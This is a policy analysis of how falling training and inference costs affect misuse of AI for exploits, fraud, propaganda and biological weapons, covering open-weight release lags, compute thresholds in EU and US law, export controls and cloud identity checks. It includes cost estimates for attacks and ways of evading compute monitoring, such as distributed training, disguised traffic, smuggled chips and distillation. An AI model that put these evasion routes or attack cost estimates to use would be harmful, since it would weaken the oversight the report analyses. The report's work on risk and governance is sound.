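A model replaces more labour in fraud that depends on long conversations. Suppose a fraudster sends a victim 100 replies over several weeks. If a model rereads the conversation before each reply, and the conversation averages 10,000 tokens, it reads a million tokens in total, which costs 12 cents at the price of Phi 4. A person who spent a minute on each reply would need an hour and 40 minutes. Human time used to limit how many victims a gang could talk to at once, and a model largely removes that limit. The low cost suggests that, for this kind of fraud, a model's ability will matter more than its price. AISI has built a framework for measuring how much models help with three complicated kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

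For propaganda, the largest cost may be checking the output. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compares paying people to write posts with paying them to read a model's posts and throw out the bad ones. In simplified form, the model saves money if

(c + r) ÷ p < w

where c is the cost of generating a post, r the cost of reading it, p the share of posts that are usable, and w the cost of writing one by hand. Reading is much quicker than writing, so Musser estimates that a model pays for itself even if only about a quarter of its posts are usable. A very reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70 percent. Cheaper tokens reduce only c, which is already small next to r. The big saving would come when propagandists trust a model enough to stop checking, and then tokens would be nearly the whole cost of the text.

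Musser also finds that when companies monitor their models and close suspicious accounts, they impose little cost on propagandists who can switch to an open model. Even a state that runs many large campaigns a year would be unlikely to save money by training its own model for them. Campaigns also need accounts that platforms don't delete and real people who read the posts, and cheap inference helps less with those than with writing text.

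### The binding cost for each hazard

The binding cost is the one an actor would have to reduce to do more harm. The table assumes an actor with a budget of a few thousand dollars and no special access to closed models.

| Hazard | What the model's work costs | What binds | Effect of a tenfold fall in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for widely used software | $1,000 to $2,000, where a model can do it | A capable open model, then set-up and delivery | Considerable for individuals, small for funded groups |
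| Break-in at one hardened network | $168 with a closed model | Access without safeguards, then avoiding detection | Almost none |
| Attacks on thousands of organisations | $1 to $170 per attempt | Running cost, and how many targets neglect basic security | Ten times as many attempts |
| Biological weapon | About $100 for 1,000 long answers | Laboratory skill, materials and safeguards | Almost none, unless agents can rebuild restricted tools |
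| Personalised fraud by bulk email | A fraction of a cent per message | Running cost | Can turn a loss into a profit |
| Fraud through long conversations | About 12 cents per victim | Finding victims and collecting the money | Small |
| Influence campaigns | A fraction of a cent per post | Checking posts, keeping accounts and reaching readers | Small until propagandists stop checking |

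## Forecasts that track the two costs separately

Someone with a few thousand dollars who wants to misuse a capable model usually has to wait until a developer publishes one. Most forecasts of how AI abilities spread leave out this wait. They project training costs and count a group as having an ability once it could afford to train a model that has it.

### The price of training an older model

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected training costs for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, by combining two trends. Chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every 8.4 months. Together they cut the cost of training a model to a given ability about 3.7× a year, with chips contributing 1.39× and algorithms 2.69×.

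| Level of ability | Cost when new | Cost later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $50 million in 2022 | $4 million in 2024, $250,000 in 2026 |
| Frontier model of 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30 million in 2029, $2 million in 2031 |
| Frontier model of 2028 | $10 billion | $160 million in 2031, $10 million in 2033 |

Scharre rounds this to a thousandfold fall in five years, though the two rates give about 740-fold. The 2024 figure held up well against the $5.6 million DeepSeek stated for V3 that December. The 2026 figure is harder to check, because few people would spend $250,000 training a model as good as GPT-4 when they can download a better one for free.

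Scharre also estimated how export controls would affect a country that could get no chips better than those of 2020. Training a new frontier model would cost it twice as much as its rivals in 2022, nearly four times as much in 2024 and about ten times as much by 2027. But its algorithms would keep improving, so a 2026 frontier model that at first cost it more than $10 billion would cost around $50 million by 2030. Scharre concluded that such a country would reach any given capability level two to three years after the leaders. Algorithmic progress of 2.69× a year would cancel a tenfold cost penalty in ln(10) ÷ ln(2.69), or 2.3, years. Scher's catch-up rate of 20× a year would cancel it in nine months.

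Chinese developers have in fact trailed by months. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the frontier overall. Scharre assumed perfect enforcement, and warned that smuggling and rented computing could undermine it. Nvidia had also sold Chinese companies about 100,000 slightly weakened chips before the United States banned those. The projection covers only what a country can train for itself, so it leaves out distillation. Scharre discusses published weights and mentions an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 that took 19 hours to train, but the cost curves do not account for published weights.

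### Pricing an expert that nobody has trained

Advocates of AI nonproliferation have extended the same trend to abilities that no model had when they wrote. Their main example is an AI that could replace an expert biologist. To estimate the compute needed to train one, they borrow a method from Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), who asked how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's scientific writing from a human's. The better the model predicts human text, the more the judge has to read. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, then give the compute at which the judge could read a whole scientific paper and still not tell the difference. They estimate this at about 10^35 FLOP, roughly five billion times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

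The advocates expect a leading company to afford such a run by the early 2030s, and the price to fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^35 FLOP would cost about $2 × 10^17, some two thousand times the world's yearly output. If the cost fell 3.9× a year, it would take about 18 years to reach $5 million. Those dates therefore hold only if the ability needs far less compute, which the advocates think likely, since they treat 10^35 as an upper bound. OpenAI's o3 was trained with far less than that and already outscored specialist virologists on practical questions, so the method gives little indication of when a model could help with a biological weapon.

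The advocates also compare AI with cryptography. The US government kept a near-monopoly on strong encryption while the necessary machines cost millions of dollars, and lost it as computers became cheap. This history is better evidence about running costs than about acquisition costs. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, so anyone could have it for free, but ordinary people could not afford computers fast enough to run it until the early 1990s.

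The argument is stronger on theft. As training costs fall, more companies own dangerous models, and a start-up is easier to steal from than a government project. Cheaper training can therefore help people get a dangerous model by stealing it, without training one themselves.

### Whether small budgets catch up

Unlike most forecasters, the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson model training and inference costs separately in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). They call a model "meek" if somebody trains or runs it on a small, fixed budget.

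For training, they compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every model with a leader who starts at $1,000 and raises spending 3.6× a year. Better chips (1.4×) and algorithms (2.8×) help both, so the fixed budget buys 3.9× more effective compute each year and the leader's buys 14× more. The difference in loss after t years is

gap = A × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − (14^t × C₀)^(−α)]

where C₀ is the starting compute, about 10^20 FLOP, and α is 0.155. With their numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and shrinks to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader is using some 340,000 times as much compute, but each extra operation improves its predictions less and less. The timing depends heavily on α. An older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about ten years.

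The model of running costs gives a much faster result. If prices fall 9× a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's 2025 study, a user who can pay one cent per million tokens can run a model nine times larger each year. Developers normally train a model nine times larger on nine times as much text, which takes 81 times the compute. The leader's training compute grows only 14× a year, so the user's affordable model gains on the leader's until the user can run the best model there is. The user gains ground only if prices fall by more than √14, or about 3.7×, a year. Most estimates for the cheapest models exceed that rate, but Zhu's 1.7× for the whole market does not.

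The researchers' evidence that cheaper models are catching up is also stronger for inference costs than for training costs. Among models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the best have moved much closer to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers had no good data on training budgets, so they used the number of parameters instead, and by that measure the gap looked constant or even growing.

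A narrow gap in loss may still leave a wide gap in what models can do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the three earlier researchers, show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether a small budget catches up with a larger one depends on how ability is measured. If the measure has a maximum, such as a benchmark score of 100 percent, the small budget always catches up eventually. If it has no maximum, the small budget generally catches up only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

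A small drop in a model's error rate can greatly increase the length of the tasks it can complete. Suppose a task has n independent steps, and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. That is 69 steps for a model with a 1 percent error rate and 139 for one with a 0.5 percent rate. Halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

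For some dangerous abilities, most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a fixed point, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw or guiding a novice through a laboratory step. Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to reach such points eventually. There is no such point for the number of targets an attacker can reach or how quickly an attacker adapts to active defenders. Fogelson and colleagues leave for later research what happens when an actor spends a growing inference budget on more tasks, as a gang attacking thousands of companies would.

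Neither paper predicts when any ability will arrive, and both assume that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone. That assumption matters less for many users outside the richest countries. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), much of the Global South cannot train models comparable to the leading closed ones and gets access mainly through open weights. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19× a year.

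### A forecast that has come due

Some forecasters extrapolate the lag between open and closed models without estimating either cost. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around December 3. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) takes its title from this result, though Dborin did not believe it. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag that had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown.

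In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model as of December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on September 1, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Dborin extrapolated a different index, but a three-month lag on this one makes a lag of zero on that one unlikely.

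Dborin's doubts were justified. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the lag at 3.4 months in June, down from a peak of nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A line through those two points reaches zero in the spring of 2027, so the predicted date moves by months depending on which releases the forecaster includes. Raschka's figures for individual releases don't follow a steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026.

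Coding was also the field in which Interconnects expected open models to stay close, because developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. Much of this should apply to cyberattack skills, yet Barry found open models six to seven months behind there in October. A forecast for one ability can therefore be off by months for a closely related one.

### A worked forecast

The rates in this example come from the studies already described, but the prices and budgets are invented. A company spends $100 million training the first model with some harmful ability and sells access only to customers it trusts. Doing the harmful task once costs $1,000 in computing, about what Epoch AI paid for each of its Firefox exploits.

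If the cost of matching the model falls by a factor of r each year, an actor with budget B can train an equivalent after

ln($100 million ÷ B) ÷ ln(r) years

With $1 million, the ratio is 100, and the wait is 4.2 years at 3× a year, 1.5 years at 20× and 1.1 years at 60×. The next table applies the formula to five groups.

| Actor and budget | At 3× a year | At 20× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or large company, $100 million | At once | At once | At once |
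| Smaller AI company, $10 million | 2.1 years | 9 months | 7 months |
| Criminal group, $1 million | 4.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Committed individual, $10,000 | 8.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Casual individual, $100 | 12.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 years |

The bottom rows overstate what small budgets can do. Better methods have helped small training runs much less than large ones, and at the gains of 2.5× a year seen with nanochat, the committed individual would wait ten years.

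If another developer instead publishes an equivalent model after four to seven months, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 after Mythos Preview, the criminal group and the committed individual can use the ability earlier than they could train it at any of the three rates. Only the smaller AI company might finish its own model about as early, and only at the rate of 60× a year.

Publishing a model gives the committed individual access to it, but $10,000 covers only ten tasks at $1,000 each. A year later, the same task would cost $200 if prices fall 5× a year, or $77 if they fall 13×.

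| Budget | Tasks on release | A year later, at 5× | A year later, at 13× |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 50 | 130 |
| $100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Casual individuals are the only group that gains access because inference gets cheaper. They can afford one task about 17 months after the release if inference costs fall 5× a year, or about 11 months after it if costs fall 13× a year. There may be far more people with $100 to spare than criminal groups with $1 million, but most crimes also require skills and equipment that $100 does not buy.

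### Freezing one cost at a time

To see which change matters most, suppose that training costs fall 20× a year, running costs fall 5× a year, and the developer willing to publish has $30 million to spend. That developer can match the model after about five months. The table leaves out the time needed to train a model and prepare it for release, and assumes the company never sells access to any of these actors.

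| Actor | Both costs fall | Training cost frozen | Running cost frozen | No releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State or large company | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| Smaller AI company | 5 months | Never | 5 months | 9 months |
| Criminal group | 5 months | Never | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| Committed individual | 5 months | Never | 5 months | 3.1 years or more |
| Casual individual | 22 months | Never | Never | 4.6 years or more |

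Freezing the training cost at $100 million seems to shut out everyone except the richest, because the developer willing to publish its model has only $30 million. If a company with $100 million were equally willing to publish, the freeze would make no difference to anyone who downloads the model. Criminals don't train models themselves, so training costs affect them, like other individuals, mostly by limiting which developers can train models to publish.

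If the running cost stays constant, only the casual individual gets the model later. The others get it on the same date, but a year later the criminal group can afford 1,000 tasks instead of 5,000. For a group attacking many targets, that reduction could matter more than a few months' delay.

Forbidding releases adds four months to the smaller company's wait, about a year to the criminal group's and nearly three years to the committed individual's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) finds a similar pattern by modeling the time each group takes to find a substitute as random. A group may train its own model, copy or steal one, or use a foreign release. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ per year, the share of it that still has none after t years is e^(−λt).

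Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 per year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, though nobody has measured these rates. After one year, 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders have a substitute, but almost none of the opportunists with no other route do. Withholding a model would then delay opportunists most and sophisticated attackers least. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much harm opportunists would do, and in Commey's simulations each of four release policies came out best under some assumptions.

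A ban on releases would also have to bind nearly every capable developer. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model on December 3, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. If only Chinese developers had stopped publishing, open-weight models would have been about three months further behind. A ban also could not recall weights that had already been released. A criminal group with $1 million could train one of those older models on a closed model's answers, which would probably give the group part of the ability sooner than the 1.5 years in the table.

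The two costs would be hard to freeze separately in practice, because some improvements lower both.

### The inputs that change the answer

Whether criminals and individuals get access to a dangerous capability depends most on whether any developer able to train a model with it is willing to publish that model. If one is, when they get access depends on that developer's budget and on how fast training costs fall.

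| Publisher's budget | At 3× a year | At 20× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| $30 million | 13 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| $50 million | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |

The observed lags of four to seven months are consistent with a publisher spending tens of millions of dollars while costs fall around 20× a year, or with one spending more while costs fall more slowly. The lag alone is not enough to tell which is happening, and the difference matters if the publishing companies' spending stops growing.

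For anyone who trains a model instead of downloading one, the yearly rate at which training costs fall matters more than the first model's price. If that model had cost $1 billion, the criminal group would wait another nine months at 20× a year. With the price unchanged, a rate of 3× instead of 20× would add 2.7 years. Across Scher's 80 percent interval, from 2× to 200× a year, the group's wait ranges from 6.6 years down to 10 months.

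With a five-month release lag, running costs delay an actor longer than the release does whenever a success initially costs more than two to three times the actor's budget. Suppose a model succeeds so rarely that one success costs $100,000. The committed individual, with $10,000, gets the weights after five months and then waits another 17 months for the price to fall tenfold at 5× a year, or 11 months at 13×. At Zhu's 1.7× a year, the wait would be more than four years.

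## Controls on training compute

Few criminals will ever train a large model, but many depend on companies that do. Limits on those companies' training compute can delay the first model with a dangerous ability. They can also reduce the number of developers able to match it, and so lengthen the time before one of them publishes the weights.

### Why training is the easier stage to watch

A large training run is hard to hide. On chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 25 percent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 111 million chip-hours, or 51,000 chips working for 90 days. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running it afterwards takes only a few. In the essay for Forethought, Ord adds that developers gain a lot by keeping a training run in one data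 centre, which may need its own power plant, but can spread inference over many sites.

A small number of factories make nearly all the best AI chips. The memory and the lithography machines, which print the circuits, come from a handful of suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

Control becomes much harder once a model exists. The weights of the largest open models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints, and nobody has found a way for one government to prove to another that it has deleted them all. Barnett therefore argues that preventing a dangerous model is far easier than containing one.

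None of this helps against distillation, which can take as little as eight rented chips for four and a half days.

### The laws in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. According to Commission guidelines reprinted by PPC Land (2025), many providers that publish a model under an open licence are exempt from some documentation duties, but providers of systemic-risk models are not.

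The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. This year's amendments to the Act postponed many other rules but left the duties on the largest models in place, as the National Law Review explains.

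In the United States, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Three states have set their own threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

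| Law | Threshold | Who has the full duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any provider above the threshold | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

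The state laws mainly require disclosure. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard, so a developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

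The New York State Senate's earlier text of the state's law originally defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has neither the cost test nor the distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a similar change in the test for large developers, which now depends on revenue instead of spending on compute.

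The cost test would have weakened as chips improved. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $220 million. If chips keep improving by 1.3× a year, the same run will cost less than $100 million in about three years, and the law would no longer have covered a model trained with that much compute. The loss of the distillation clause matters more, because a student model can acquire much of a frontier model's ability while its own training uses a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the definition.

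Export controls limit the supply of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. The controls apply regardless of what the buyer plans to train, so they can affect companies that American and European safety laws don't cover.

### How cheaper training weakens a threshold

Suppose an ability takes F operations to reach today, a law sets its threshold at L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The ability drops below the threshold after

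ln(F ÷ L) ÷ ln(r) years

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now will take 10^25 in 2.1 years if the required compute falls 3× a year, and in 0.8 years if it falls 20× a year.

| Compute needed today | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |

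Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is above the European threshold, while Kimi K2.5, released five months later with nearly the same score, is below it. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, therefore had no systemic-risk duties in Europe unless the Commission chose to classify the model. Both models are below the American threshold, so the state laws may not have covered GPT-5 even when it was new.

A compute threshold meant to cover a fixed level of ability would have to fall every year. The EU chose 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed to reach the same level of ability fell 3× a year, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. If it fell 20× a year, the threshold would have to be near 10^21 FLOP, but that figure is unrealistic because small training runs have gained too little from better methods.

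### More models cross the same threshold

Rising budgets create the opposite problem by pushing more models past fixed compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that 10 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

For its projection, Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run of each future year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models would fall below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and drew samples from that distribution. In the middle scenario, the largest run grows 4.6× a year and the number of notable models published each year grows 18 percent. If investment stalls once the data centres now under construction are finished, the projected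 count for 2030 is 61. If investors spend heavily and many companies stay near the frontier, it is 528.

In mid-2026, Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP. The projected growth may have been too fast, or developers may not have disclosed some of their compute. Epoch AI's figures cover only prominent models and count all the versions built on one training run as one model, although California requires a new report for each substantially modified version. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half of them counted as notable.

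Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise a threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. Raising it makes the erosion worse. The next table shows what a threshold of 10^26 would need to become after two years, depending on what the government wants it to track.

| Aim | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|
| Cover only models close to the frontier, which grows 4.6× a year | 2.1 × 10^27 |
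| Cover a fixed ability, if the compute needed falls 3× a year | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Cover a fixed ability, if it falls 20× a year | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The highest figure is more than 8,000 times the lowest, so a single number cannot serve both aims. Most of the political pressure is to raise the threshold. Euronews (2025) reported a complaint from the technology industry group CCIA that the EU had missed a chance to raise its "outdated compute threshold". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Commission had, however, listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

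Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, so that it reflects the state of the art. This means the threshold has to rise over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027 to keep the definition focused on the frontier. This approach leaves out models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies. In its findings, the California legislature acknowledged that such models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a separate law.

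### Whether more inference defeats a threshold

Ord's objection would hold even if training never became cheaper. If a model can do better by reasoning for longer, the compute used to train it no longer limits what it can do. Ord offers a rule of thumb:

E = T + 0.7 × I

In the formula E = T + 0.7I, T is the exponent of the training compute, I is the number of tenfold increases in inference, and E is the exponent of the training compute that would have given the same performance without the extra inference. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference has E = 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs about as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and run with the usual inference. Its training compute would be below both the European and the American thresholds. Someone who cared about only a few tasks could afford the extra inference.

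Ord acknowledged that most methods of using extra inference eventually stop helping, but thought developers were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its performance was still improving.

Ruiloba Portilla replied in August 2026, in an essay written during a MIRI fellowship that does not necessarily represent the institute's view. MIRI has a direct interest in the question because its governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22 and ban post-training above 10^23. Ord's example is exactly at the limit for the ban.

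Ruiloba Portilla presents a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each tenfold reduction in training compute as evidence against Ord. But this is equivalent to 0.71 orders of magnitude less training compute for each tenfold increase in inference, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. They disagree about how far the rate holds. Scores level off in Ruiloba Portilla's data, so a 10^24 model would stop improving with more inference long before it performed like a 10^27 one.

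The levelling off is good evidence for tests that a model answers once, but weaker evidence for cyberattacks, because the analysis leaves out repeated attempts in which the user keeps only the successes. Ruiloba Portilla lists this as future work. An attacker can check whether an exploit works by running it, and Ord expected extra inference to help most on tasks that can be checked. The number of tokens that models can use before they stop improving has also grown over time on most of the tests.

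A regulator could account for inference by lowering the threshold. If long reasoning can reliably replace a tenfold increase in training compute, a law meant to cover the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations should start at 10^25. Ord considered two other changes. Counting the inference used at deployment would make the law depend on how a model is used, which is much harder to check than the model itself. A separate, lower threshold for models that have learned to reason at length would be workable, but it would complicate a rule whose main advantage is simplicity.

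A company can also use inference during training to build a strong model that it keeps for internal use. Ord points out that such a run would exceed the European threshold but bring no oversight until the company deployed the model. California and New York partly fill this gap by requiring large developers to send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. The state definitions count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but do not mention the compute used when one model writes training text for another. Ruiloba Portilla found this use of inference harder to dismiss than Ord's first example. The cost of running the Artificial Analysis index was falling at a median rate of 73× a year, which makes synthetic training data much cheaper to produce, but public data cannot show whether companies have used it to create a cycle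 of self-improvement.

### Distributed training and dangerous models below the threshold

*The Closing Window* examines a stricter system than any now in force, in which governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and let other countries verify compliance. Barnett argues that this system would work only while advanced models need large clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless.

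Distributed training could end the need for large clusters. Chips ordinarily have to be close together because they exchange updates constantly during training. In a distributed run, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their changes only occasionally, which an ordinary internet connection may be able to handle. If a government monitored only sites with more than 100 chips, an unmonitored site with 100 chips would need 15 months for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes 1.1 million chip-hours. Ten such sites together could finish it in about 46 days if they lost no efficiency.

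Frontier companies and smaller groups both publish research on distributed training. Barnett suggests that a government could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce the number of chips that may go unmonitored, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run. But monitoring smaller clusters means inspecting far more places, and a skilled group could probably disguise its traffic.

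As training needs less compute, people can also avoid monitoring more easily. One chip of the kind assumed above can do about 8 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would be within that chip's yearly capacity in 6.5 years if the compute needed falls 3× a year, or in 2.4 years if it falls 20×. These estimates are probably too short, because small runs benefit least from better methods. Barnett regards control through compute as infeasible by the time a single consumer chip is enough.

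Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research as well, since progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse. Few people can advance the frontier, so governments could keep track of them and interview them about their work. But this is far more intrusive than counting operations, and it would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and others are trying to build such systems.

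### What a threshold can still do

A training compute threshold can be useful even if followers eventually reach the same dangerous ability with less compute than the threshold. The biggest spenders usually get there first, so a well-placed threshold will normally cover them and give everyone else time to prepare before followers catch up.

The delay from these controls depends on whether the law stops the leading developer or only requires reports. Under a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP, a capability that initially needs 10^27 FLOP would arrive 2.1 years late if the compute needed falls 3× a year and 9 months late if it falls 20× a year. MIRI's proposal pairs the ban with limits on research to slow that fall. Barnett thinks some limits on research are necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months.

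A reporting law gives officials and defenders earlier notice of a dangerous capability but does not delay it. The notice helps only if it arrives in time for them to act. A developer can publish its risk summary on the day it releases a model, which leaves no time before the public has access. Summaries of internal use could arrive sooner, but they are due only every three months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about seven weeks after analysts assume its training ended, so officials might not yet have received a summary that mentioned it.

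The state laws also don't slow companies that publish weights. Crowell & Moring notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the company is based. But a foreign company with revenue below $500 million has only the lighter duties, and a model like Kimi K2.5 is exempt. The laws can give defenders notice of the first closed model with a new cyber skill, but they have no effect on the open model that copies it a few months later.

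### What export controls do to the supply of open models

Chip controls affect followers directly by making compute scarcer and more expensive in the targeted country. Falling training costs eventually offset the added expense, as in Scharre's projection, and how long this takes depends on how much the controls raise the cost of each run.

| Extra cost of compute | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 20× a year |
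|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 15 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 9 months |

The higher cost also reduces the number of companies that can train a strong model at any given time. At ten times the price, the final run for Kimi K2.5 would cost $130 million instead of $13 million. If ten companies in the country could afford the lower price and two could afford the higher one, and each had the 20 percent chance of publishing assumed earlier, the chance that at least one publishes would fall from 89 percent to 36 percent. It would then rise over the following months as training got cheaper and more companies could afford the run.

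The controls have never been as tight as this example assumes, and Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no trace in sales or financial records. The paper recommends that new chips report their location and stop working if someone disables the function. It also recommends controls on the equipment for making chips, because a country with its own advanced factories would no longer depend on imports. Any chips that evade the controls before a tracking system exists will be hard to recover, because tracking new chips at the factory is easier than finding those already sold.

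Export controls also do not affect publishers in other countries. Even if they had stopped every Chinese release, the public would have gained access to a given ability only about three months later, which is the gap between the best Chinese and American open-weight models.

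## Controls on running, renting and releasing models

Limits on training compute can delay the development of a dangerous model, but they don't affect one that already exists. Governments and companies can still influence who runs such a model, how many tasks they can afford to run and whether its developer publishes the weights. Most of these controls depend on a company being able to refuse access, so they become much less effective once the weights are public.

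### Identity checks at cloud companies

The largest open models need a server that few individuals own, so most people who download one have to rent a server to run it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have had to verify the identity of a foreign customer who only ran a downloaded model, but not report them.

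Identity checks raise the cost of hardware for anyone who has to stay anonymous. A server that can run GLM-5.3 rents for about $16 an hour, while buying its eight H200 chips would cost $240,000, assuming $30,000 each. If every cloud company in the world checked its customers perfectly, a would-be attacker with $10,000 would have to use a model that fits on a home graphics card. Those models reach a given ability about ten months after the best closed models, while open models that need a server take four to seven months. Perfect checks would therefore delay this person by three to six months.

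Checks would achieve less in practice, because an attacker can use a stolen identity, a front company or a cloud provider in a country that doesn't require them. A company that rents out whole machines also usually can't see what customers do with them.

Hosting companies that sell access to open models by the token process every request themselves, so they could refuse dangerous ones. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, argues that policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Few hosts seem to refuse dangerous requests. None of the companies that gave Epoch AI access to GLM-5.3 interfered while Epoch's researchers built Firefox exploits.

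### Limits on chips

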